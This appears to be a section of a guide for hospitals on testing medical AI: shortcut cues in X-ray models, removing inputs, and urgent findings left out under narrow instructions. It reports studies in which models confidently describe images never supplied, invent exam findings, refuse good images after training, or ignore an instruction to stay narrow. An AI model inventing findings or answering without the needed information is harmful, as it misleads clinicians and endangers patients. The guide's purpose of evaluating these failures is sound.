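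A computer can search for subgroups nobody has named by clustering images that the network represents similarly and comparing the clusters' error rates. In the pneumothorax data, this produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. The method found nothing useful in a collection of limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that it can fail because training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation in how an image was made. The clusters may therefore not reflect that variation, even when it is causing errors.

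The next step is to test the model at another site, which exposed the problem in the pneumonia and COVID-19 models. This test detects a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new site. Doctors everywhere put drains in patients with a pneumothorax, so a model that detects drains may do equally well at the next hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest, both at their own hospitals and at outside ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, part of the score at the outside hospitals also comes from a shortcut. A failure can also go unnoticed when the new site has few cases. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence interval around the model's score of 0.815 there ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

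The direct test of a suspected cue is to change it and leave everything else alone. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's estimated odds of disease fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose about a millionfold for the second. Because any edit can disturb a network, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the first image's odds as much as the marker swap did, but four raised the second image's odds more. Without that control, the hospital cannot tell whether the model relies on the marker or is reacting to the cutting and pasting. The test does not help with a cue that nobody suspects or one that is spread through the whole image, such as sharpness.

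Clinicians who inspect a model can find cues that nobody suspected it was using. A radiologist found the drain problem by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Clinicians can inspect a record-based model in a similar way using Caruana and colleagues' curves, and a doctor needs no training in statistics to object that asthma should not protect anyone. But a reviewer can miss a pattern that is rare or invisible to the eye. Zech and colleagues learned only after reviewing images by hand that Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used different makes of portable scanner, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, can show that a model relied on a marker in the corner. They help less when the coloured area is the lung, because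 they don't show what in the lung mattered.

The last check measures how well a model performs with the cue alone. Zech and colleagues ranked patients only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, ignoring the images, and got an AUROC of 0.861. The model's 0.931 is therefore weaker evidence that it detects pneumonia from the images. For a record-based score, the equivalent check is to give a model the times of test orders but not the results. For a language model that accepts images, it is to ask the question without the image.

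*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a repeatable test for shortcuts in a dataset, using networks that each respond to a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither. A positive result doesn't show that a given model used the shortcut, and a negative result applies only to the cues tested.

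### Whether newer models still do this

Most of these experiments used networks from 2020 or earlier, each trained on fairly small datasets for a fixed list of findings. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The evidence so far doesn't show that more varied training data removes shortcuts, though it might reduce the influence of any single hospital's quirks.

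Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, tested this with an image generator that adds a chosen abnormality to a real, normal X-ray. They gave the original and altered images to four models, two of them foundation models. In every model, adding one abnormality changed the scores for all the others. When they added a lung mass, the foundation model Ark+'s scores for every other finding rose by 20 to 58 percentile points, although Ark+ relied on such cues less than the other three models. These models seem to respond partly to general signs of illness, which a test set would not reveal if its sick patients tend to have several findings at once.

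The size of the effect is uncertain because the generator is imperfect. For most findings, it enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images when the edit did not call for it, and a model that reports an enlarged heart in those images is correct. Radiologists judged 93% of the altered images realistic, but the set they reviewed included no real images for comparison. An enlarged heart would not explain a higher score for hernia, though, so the effect is probably real but smaller than it appears.

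Chest drains also still affect model performance. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite earlier work in which six models trained to match images with text all did better on X-rays with drains. They trained a simple classifier on the internal features of one of the six, MedCLIP. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2019.

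That smaller gap does not rule out reliance on drains, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. A model that added a fixed amount to its score whenever it detected a drain would have the same AUROC within each group as one that ignored drains, since every score in a group would shift equally. Once a threshold was applied to the scores, the shift would cause false alarms in patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, and missed cases in patients with a pneumothorax but no drain. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another network had labelled the X-rays without pneumothorax, and when the researchers looked at five images, three labelled as having no drain did contain one. Pedersen and colleagues also found the classifier overconfident both with and without drains.

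### Which remedies have held up

Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on NIH X-rays together with altered copies. Its AUROC rose by 3% to 19% on held-out images from the NIH and from the hospital whose X-rays were used to train the generator. On outside data, it rose by 1% to 11% for five of six findings, though models trained on much larger collections still did better. The new model also acquired an opposite fault. Each altered image had only one added abnormality, so the model tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, as it often is in real patients.

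Developers can instead train a model to ignore a cue they have identified. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs between patients well enough to stand and those confined to bed. Their model performed better at an outside hospital than a standard one. The method needs a label for the cue, and it cannot work where the cue and the disease coincide completely, as they did in the COVID-19 collections. More data does not reliably fix the problem either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which recommends checking a collection for such cues before training.

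A hospital buying a finished product can't retrain it, but it can sometimes keep misleading cues out of the input. For example, a skin clinic can photograph a mole before anyone marks it. Clinicians can't remove a chest drain just to take an X-ray, so a hospital testing pneumothorax software should measure its sensitivity separately in patients who have not yet had a drain.

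## Testing what the system does when information is absent

The last check for shortcuts was to remove an input and see how much accuracy remained. The same experiment shows how a system behaves when information is missing in routine use, such as when a file fails to upload, a laboratory result is late or a patient forgets to mention something. The system may point out the gap, or it may give a definite answer without the information needed for it, which is called *over-commitment*. A wrong over-committed answer is usually a *silent failure*, because nothing in it would prompt anyone to check it.

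### How to run the test

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that takes a typed note and a picture of the ECG. Testers collect past cases with known answers and change only what the model receives.

1. Choose cases whose answer depends on the tracing. Ask two clinicians to answer each one from the note alone, and drop any case that they can answer.
2. Run every case complete, using the product's own screen and instructions.
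3. Delete the tracing, leave everything else alone and do not mention the deletion. Record the answer and, separately, whether the response flags the gap, declines to answer or asks for the tracing.
4. Insert a blank picture, then a genuine tracing from another patient.
5. Insert a tracing that supports a different answer. The correct answer has now changed, so the model's answer should change too.

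A score computed from the health record also needs to be tested with data missing. Testers can clear the natriuretic peptide field, then check whether the risk estimate changes and whether the screen shows that the result is missing.

Results are usually summarized as the share of accuracy that remains after an input channel is removed, which is misleading without a correction for lucky guesses. If *a* is the accuracy with the channel, *b* the accuracy without it and *c* the accuracy of random guessing, the corrected share is (*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*). For example, a model that gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right with images and 50% right without them keeps 71% of its accuracy, but the corrected share is 0 because random guessing would also score 50%.

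### Exam questions without their images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the accompanying images. Each question included a short case description and at least one image. On 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.89% with the images and 67.56% without them. On 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, its score fell much less, from 86.59% to 82.91%.

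Neither result shows that GPT-5 ignores images. A case description often reveals the diagnosis, and clinicians who rated the question sets found the JAMA questions mostly answerable from the text. A good doctor would also keep most of her score on them without the images. The more informative test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Their text contains very little information, sometimes just a request for the diagnosis.

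| GPT-5 on NEJM questions | With images | Without images | Share retained | Share retained, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 743 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 84% | 78% |
| 175 that require the image | 66.28% | 37.71% | 57% | 38% |

The last column assumes five options per question, so guessing would score 20%, or about 35 of the 175 questions. GPT-5 got 116 right with the images and 66 without them. It therefore kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing when it lacked images that were supposed to be essential.

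At least some of that advantage came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the level expected by chance. If it had only memorized the right answers, it should still have chosen them. The fall fits better with guessing from how the original options related to each other, or with having memorized whole questions. With the images, the same replacement raised its score to 90.9%, presumably because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

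Testers need to record refusals separately from wrong answers. Without images, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got only 6 of the 175 questions right (3.4%) because it often refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want from a model with no image. Judged on accuracy alone, it looks far worse than GPT-5. Correcting for chance does not help, because the formula assumes that a model without information will guess, and so it gives GPT-4o a negative share.

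Each prompt told the model to reply only with one of the options, which may have discouraged other models from refusing. Gu and colleagues also tried replacing one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's score without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. A guesser would gain about as much from having four options instead of five, so GPT-5 probably seldom chose "Unknown". They describe this gain as consistent across models, but in their figures the score of o3, another OpenAI model, fell by about three points. The scoring also treated "Unknown" as a wrong answer, so this was not a fair test of whether the models would admit uncertainty.

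For the substitution test, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that supported a different option. GPT-5's score fell from 83.33% to 51.67%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.83% to 47.50%. GPT-4o's score, which was already low with the original images, rose slightly from 36.67% to 41.67%.

A model that ignored the images would have kept giving the original answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases. Its remaining errors may have occurred because the new images were harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, or because the text outweighed the image. Testers can help separate these explanations by counting how many wrong answers match the original correct answer. If the new images are just difficult, the errors should be spread more widely across the options. Clinicians should also answer the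 altered questions to confirm that the new image supports the new answer.

### Answers about images nobody supplied

Multiple-choice scores don't show what a model would write in a report. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, examined free-text answers. It defines a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent image without expressing uncertainty or presenting the description as hypothetical. This differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model may add a false detail to its description of a real image.

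In one study, researchers asked a range of models, including GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. Asked whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, GPT-5 returned a structured report describing clear lungs, a heart of normal size and no acute abnormality. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

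The 60% figure covers questions about birds, paintings and circuit diagrams as well as medical ones, so it is not a rate for medical questions. GPT-5 scored the answers, including its own, and any response it did not mark as uncertain or as mentioning a missing image counted as a mirage. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' ordinary chat windows than through the interfaces software developers use, but stating in the prompt that there was one attachment brought the rates back up. A doctor who tries the test in a chat window may therefore get a more reassuring result than the hospital would get from a product built on the same model.

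Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, ECG, pathology slide or skin photograph, 200 times for each type. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but it invented a disease more often than both combined. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. If an ECG failed to upload, a model like this could trigger an emergency response for a healthy patient, while a report like GPT-5's could reassure a sick one.

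Asadi and colleagues also ran the removal test on six public benchmarks, three of them medical, and report that four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. That range is not corrected for chance, and one of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark of five-option questions, their counts imply that GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro 49%, or 52% and 31% after correcting for chance. The models still did much better than guessing, but the uncorrected range understates how much the images mattered.

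GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Benchmark developers often use the guessing prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some. The score difference is also the reason not to mention the deletion in step 3.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 practice questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, without giving it the X-rays. On questions held back for testing, it beat every image-reading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, so its score doesn't show that it knew any radiology. The radiologists had not had 100,000 practice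 questions to learn those patterns from. A claim that software beats radiologists on such a benchmark means little without a text-only score to compare it with.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning up benchmarks by discarding every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The method discards questions that a model guessed correctly by luck and keeps those on which the model's habits led it to a wrong answer. The remaining scores can help to rank the models against each other, as intended, but they do not measure how well any of them interprets images.

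It is not yet clear what happens inside a model that produces a mirage. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that some models answer from patterns in the text, while others, or the same models on other questions, form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If so, rewriting benchmark questions would address only the reliance on text patterns. They found that the internal activity of two open models differed between mirage-like responses and others, even when the models had the image. But they labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, which can also happen when the text is sufficient and the model reads the image correctly.

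### Training models to decline

Ordinary training data pair each question with an image that answers it, so a model is never rewarded for declining to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained models to answer only when the image was correct. They trained ten openly available models this way, some of them several times from different random starting points, and tested them on 1,000 new questions about medical images, documents and video frames.

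Before this training, the models responded as if an unsuitable image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and afterwards in 3% to 18%. These are averages for four training runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
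| Wrong image of the same kind | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training almost eliminated answers about blank images, but it reduced answers about wrong images of the same kind much less. In a hospital, a wrong image of the same kind could be another patient's chest X-ray. Software can catch many of these mix-ups without AI by checking that the patient identifiers on the image and the request match.

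The training also caused false refusals, at rates that varied widely between runs of the same training procedure. Across the four Qwen runs, the trained model declined to answer about 3.5% to 25% of questions with correct images. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, it declined 44.3%, and accuracy on questions with correct images fell from 52.9% before the training to 35.9%. Fewer mirages tended to come with more false refusals. Developers can adjust this balance after training. For one Qwen run, Ahmed and colleagues reduced false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. A hospital would have to decide which error is worse for it. Clinicians who see the software refuse one in four good images may stop using it or start ignoring its refusals.

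Ahmed and colleagues also found that training Qwen only on complete cases, meaning questions with correct images, raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. The rate was still 77.3% when the training included text questions that it should refuse but no unsuitable images. A vendor that adapts a model to a hospital's own archive should therefore repeat the removal test afterwards. Telling the original Qwen model to answer directly also doubled its mirage rate, to 89.9%.

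The exact rates are uncertain because the automated judge that identified mirages agreed only moderately with human raters. It overcounted mirages, so the true rates are probably lower. Wrong images of the same kind were difficult for people too, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases. Most of the models were much smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots. In the Qwen family, larger models had lower mirage rates to begin with, but the largest still answered 28% of the time when it should have declined.

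### Conversations with half a message missing

A missing image is an easy gap to define, but a typed history can be incomplete without looking incomplete. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026), a physician, set out to extend the work of Gu and colleagues, since published in *Nature Medicine*, to open conversation. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public benchmark, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models then replied to what was left. A suitable reply could acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. A confident, definitive answer counted as over-commitment.

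Because such replies have no answer key, Afrasyab used language models as judges. At first, GPT-5.5 judged all the replies, including its own. Afrasyab then had all four models judge every reply and recalculated each model's rate, leaving out that model's own verdicts.

| Model | Over-commitment, judged by GPT-5.5 | Over-commitment, judged by the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
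| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 dropped from second place to third when it no longer judged its own replies. Part of the difference was because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After allowing for that, Afrasyab estimates that it favoured its own replies by about ten percentage points, but with only 50 conversations this could be chance.

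Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab also rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The automated judges credited suitable caution in 66% to 84% of these replies, depending on the judge, while the independent clinicians did so in 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges approved, so using more judges did not remove the need for a doctor's opinion. But the two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies, so some of the gap between judges and clinicians comes from differences in what doctors consider cautious enough. A hospital that wants to automate the scoring should first agree on a written standard, then have at least two clinicians apply it to a sample and compare their ratings with the judge's.

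Some of the deletions were also badly made. The 50 rated replies came from 33 different shortened messages. Afrasyab found that 24 of these messages broke off in the middle of a word, 14 still contained enough information for an answer, and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help, where clinical caution is not the right standard. A word cut in half signals that something is missing, but a patient who forgets to mention her chemotherapy leaves no such clue. When Afrasyab looked only at clinical questions that had lost relevant information, the gap between the automated judges and the majority of the human raters widened from 21 points to 29. The bad deletions therefore don't fully explain the judges' leniency, although Afrasyab did this sorting alone.

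A better method is to remove one decisive fact and leave a message that still reads naturally. For the breathless woman, testers could delete only the sentence about sleeping on three pillows. Clinicians would decide beforehand what a suitable reply to the shortened history should contain, such as a question about her breathing when she lies flat.

Afrasyab's multiple-choice tests show that deleting information can give misleading results when the questions can be answered without it. These tests removed the case description and added an option stating that there was not enough information. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the four models chose a definite answer 10% to 20% of the time. On another set, MedMCQA, they did so 86% to 92% of the time, but its questions are short and a reader can often answer them without the deleted part. Taken alone, the MedMCQA result would make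 all four models look reckless. Claude Opus 4.8, which did best in conversation, had the highest rate of definite answers on MedQA, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A good result in one format may not carry over to the other.

Newer models have replaced all four of these, as well as GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 from the image tests. Their exact rates may not apply to current versions, but a newer model is not necessarily safer. GPT-4o often refused to answer where GPT-5 guessed, and Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could have a higher mirage rate than older ones. The hospital therefore has to test the version it will use.

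### Whether the system asks for what it lacks

When information is missing, the best response is often to ask for it. To check whether a system will ask, testers need a patient who knows the answer but won't volunteer it. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of AI co-clinician, a Google system that talks to patients over live video. Ten resident doctors played the patients in 20 scripted cases, and the scripts specified what they should reveal only if asked. In a case of back pain, for example, the system had to ask about fever, chills and intravenous drug use, any of which could point to a serious infection.

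The actors scored each consultation immediately afterwards. For comparison, they also consulted primary care physicians and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime voice model.

| Part of the consultation | Physicians | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for warning signs | 86.67% | 66.67% | 20.00% |
| Physical examination by video | 73.19% | 51.47% | 17.83% |

AI co-clinician came closer to the physicians on a general rating of its list of possible diagnoses, scoring 73.33% against their 84.17%. A consultation can therefore look competent overall even though the system never asked a vital question. In the depression case, for instance, it did not screen properly for self-harm. Shah and colleagues found that their scores for specific tasks in each case were generally more consistent between actors than many of the broader ratings, which is another reason to write down the essential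 questions in advance.

The comparison with GPT-Realtime is somewhat uneven because that model could not process continuous video and had to request still frames. The actors also knew when they were talking to a physician, which may have affected their scores.

Shah and colleagues reviewed recordings of the AI consultations and found a problem they call *contextual completion*. The system sometimes reported examination findings that fitted the expected course of the case but that nobody had elicited or observed, including sounds a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. In a case of pancreatitis, it inferred rebound tenderness (pain when a hand pressing on the abdomen is lifted) without asking the questions needed to establish it. A few dozen simulated consultations cannot show how common this would be in practice.

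Contextual completion resembles a mirage, but the video was working and only one step of the examination was missing. Deleting the whole video channel might not reveal it. Reviewers need to take each finding in the system's summary and look for the moment in the recording when someone observed it. (Checking for findings that were visible but went unreported requires a different test.)

### What patients leave out

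The actors in Google's study were doctors, who could recognize a relevant question and answer it clearly. Members of the public may find that harder. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with a language model or, in the control group, a source of their own choosing. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since superseded.

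| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenarios directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. The models identified the conditions when given the full scenario, so they evidently had enough medical knowledge, but most of that benefit was lost in conversation. According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Participants could also have received the right suggestion and not acted on it. The results therefore do not show how much of the loss came from incomplete histories alone.

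The participants worked from written scenarios rather than their own symptoms. Real patients know more about how they feel, but they may also be frightened or too unwell to type much. Newer models may ask better questions than the three in this study, but that still needs testing with people, because Bean and colleagues found that neither medical knowledge benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with human participants. A vendor that has tested its system only with another language model playing the patient has not shown that the system asks people better questions.

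A hospital could run a small version of the study before offering such a system to patients. It would recruit people without medical training, describe each case to them in everyday language and let them type in their own words. Clinicians would mark the decisive facts in each case beforehand and then look for them in the conversation. If the participant never mentioned a fact and the system never asked, the system's questions need improving. If the system asked but the participant misunderstood, the wording of the question is at fault. If the fact was in the conversation but had no effect on the advice, better questions will not help.

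## Testing for findings outside the question asked

A system can leave a fact it was given out of its answer because the request was about something else. Suppose the breathless woman has a chest CT scan. The written findings mention a small lung nodule and, two lines later, a tension pneumothorax, which can be fatal within minutes. A doctor pastes the findings into a language model and asks for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The reply covers the nodule's size, its likely causes and the date of the next scan, but doesn't mention the pneumothorax.

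To check whether a system reports urgent findings it wasn't asked about, testers need cases that contain such a finding and a question about something else. Deleting inputs would not expose a failure to report them, because that failure can occur when no inputs are missing.

### Why a finding goes unreported

Some products have no output for some findings. The radiology software company Oxipit (2026) lists three targets for its chest CT product, CT Eye: signs of a clot in the lung's arteries, nodules, and consolidation (patches of lung filled with fluid or other material). A tear in the aorta is not on the list, so a scan showing one could produce no alert. A hospital can estimate this risk from its own archive by counting how often scans ordered for a suspected clot showed some other emergency. Staff also need to know that a blank result means only that the software detected none of its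 three targets, not that the scan is normal.

A general model that accepts images can write about any finding, but it may be unable to detect some findings. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tested five openly available models by asking them directly about pneumothorax (collapsed lung). HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 cases, while Lingshu found 67%. The two models that found none still wrote fluent explanations that named the signs of pneumothorax but said they were absent. A broader question would probably not have helped these two models, because they missed the finding even when asked about it directly.

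A narrow request explains a missed finding only if the same model reports that finding when asked an open question about the same input. A test therefore has to include both requests.

### The same omission in human readers

Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in chest CTs, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 (83%) did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Doctors can miss real disease in the same way. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a report in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

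Finding one abnormality can also make a reader less likely to find another, an effect called satisfaction of search. The name comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists stop looking once they find something. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* describes an early test in which radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on X-rays with one. A newer experiment, *Satisfaction of search*, used a task designed to resemble medical image reading and did link missed second targets to stopping early. *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises readers to survey the whole image before concentrating on the main lesion.

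An alert from narrow software could lead a radiologist to stop searching too early, as a first finding can. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives an illustrative case in which a radiologist and an AI system both identify a suspicious lesion in the left breast. The radiologist then stops searching and misses a cluster of calcium specks in the right breast. To measure this effect, a hospital would give radiologists images with two abnormalities, only one of which the software can flag. The radiologists would read the images with and without the software, and the hospital would score only whether they found the other abnormality.

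### A paired test for language models

Shin built 64 short radiology texts by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight emergencies, such as a tension pneumothorax or free air under the diaphragm. Shin then gave every text to four models with each of three instructions: work up the nodule in detail (focused), report the nodule and nothing else (strict), or report all clinically significant findings (open).

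For each text, let *R*(open) be 1 if the model reports the emergency under the open instruction and 0 otherwise, and define *R*(task) the same way for a narrow instruction. The gap is *R*(open) − *R*(task). Shin averages it only over texts where *R*(open) is 1, so the result is the share of emergencies reported under the open instruction that the model does not report under the narrow one.

| Model | Focused: emergency reported | Strict: emergency reported | Open: emergency reported |
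|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

A hospital that copies this design should also report the cases that the average excludes. Suppose a model reports 40 of 50 emergencies when asked openly and 10 of those 40 when asked narrowly. The gap is 75%, or 30 of the 40, which excludes the ten emergencies that the model missed with either request. In routine use, with the narrow request, it would report only 10 of the 50.

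Shin then tried three larger models on 24 of the texts. GPT-5 reported the emergency in none of its valid responses to either narrow instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in 0% to 9%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83% to 96%. All three reported every emergency when asked an open question. The GPT-5 result is less certain because many of its responses were empty after it used up its output allowance on reasoning. Only nine pairs remained for the focused instruction, so a model that mentioned the emergency a third of the time could still score zero by chance.

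The models generally completed the focused task they were given. In a later re-run, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases but omitted the emergency in 80%. It would have scored well on an evaluation that covered only the nodule plan.

Shorter replies left out more. When Shin asked a single narrow question about the nodule, replies averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the emergency. With three questions, replies averaged 1,046 characters and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the emergency in 88% of cases, but the two OpenAI models still never reported it. Length therefore does not fully explain the omissions. A product that limits the model's answer to one line could still make omissions more common, so testers should use the format that doctors will see.

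### How far to trust these numbers

The study has one author. Its 64 texts come from only 16 templates, so they are not independent tests. When Shin accounted for this, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 8% result widened from 2–14% to 0–23%.

Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the replies, with spot checks by Shin. The judges agreed closely, but no radiologist checked whether they were right. They also read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply. When they read whole replies in the re-run three weeks later, the two OpenAI models' rates of reporting the emergency rose from 8–9% to 19–20%. The judges may have initially missed some emergencies mentioned late in long replies, but the tested models may also have changed between runs. An omission rate of 80% is still very high for a finding that the same models almost always report when asked openly. The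 exact percentages and the ranking of companies are less certain.

The evidence from images is more limited. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on 12 chest images and asked models either to count the ribs or to describe everything they saw. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs, but reported it in 96% of open descriptions. This result is for a star rather than a disease, and two of the 12 images were actually an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment, though removing them hardly changed the result. In a pilot with real X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked for an open description but omitted it when counting ribs. Shin could not give a reliable rate because the judges disagreed about the findings and some models refused to read the X-rays.

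### Whether the models were only following instructions

One could object that the models made no error, because they were asked about the nodule and answered that question. Shin replies that instructions also narrow people's attention. Drew's radiologists missed the gorilla because they were looking for nodules. This reply supports the comparison with human readers but doesn't show that the models' omission is a fault.

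A doctor who asks for a nodule work-up would expect a colleague to mention a tension pneumothorax, and the request doesn't tell a model to leave it out. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists train to detect findings outside the original question and are usually expected to report them. The same review notes that many such findings need no action and that reporting them can cause worry and unnecessary care. The expectation is therefore much stronger for emergencies than for harmless cysts.

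The objection does hold for the strict instruction. Those scores of zero show little more than that a model told to mention nothing else obeyed. Claude Opus 4.8 disobeyed, reporting the emergency in 96% of cases even when it was told that safety warnings were forbidden and that including one would count as failing the task. Most hospitals would want that behaviour in an emergency, but it also means they could not rely on an instruction alone to keep the model to one narrow task.

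If the instruction causes the omission, rewording it may be the easiest fix. Shin tested three instructions but not the obvious compromise, which is to work up the nodule and also mention anything urgent. A hospital can add that wording to its own test. Doctors will not remember to type it every time, so the vendor would have to build it into the product's standing instructions.

### Adding a second, open-ended reading

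Shin tested a different remedy, in which a second model checks the first one's report. GPT-4o-mini wrote the nodule work-up and omitted the emergency in all 24 texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received the work-up, the original description and an instruction to flag any critical finding missing from the work-up. It flagged the emergency in all 24. Sonnet had omitted about half the emergencies when asked only for a nodule work-up, so the improvement seems to come more from the open instruction than from a better model.

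Shin also ran the second reading on 24 texts with no emergency, and it raised three false alerts, which Shin reports as 12%. None contained an invented acute finding. One was an objection to the follow-up plan for the nodule, and the other two were about reassuring statements missing from the work-up.

Even a modest false-alert rate produces many false alerts when emergencies are rare. Suppose a hospital runs the second reading on 10,000 reports, 100 of which omit an emergency, and the second reading catches all 100. At a 12% false-alert rate, the other 9,900 reports produce 1,188 false alerts, so only about 8% of all alerts are real. The 12% estimate comes from only 24 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

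| False-alert rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 267 | 100 | 27% |
| 12% | 1,188 | 100 | 8% |
| 32% | 3,168 | 100 | 3% |

Checking the 1,288 alerts in the middle row would take about 21 hours at a minute each and find 100 emergencies, which many hospitals would think worthwhile. If only 10 of the 10,000 reports omitted an emergency, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real, and staff might soon stop reading them. A rule that forwards an alert only when it names an acute finding would have blocked all three of Shin's false alerts, but a hospital would need to test that rule on far more than 24 cases.

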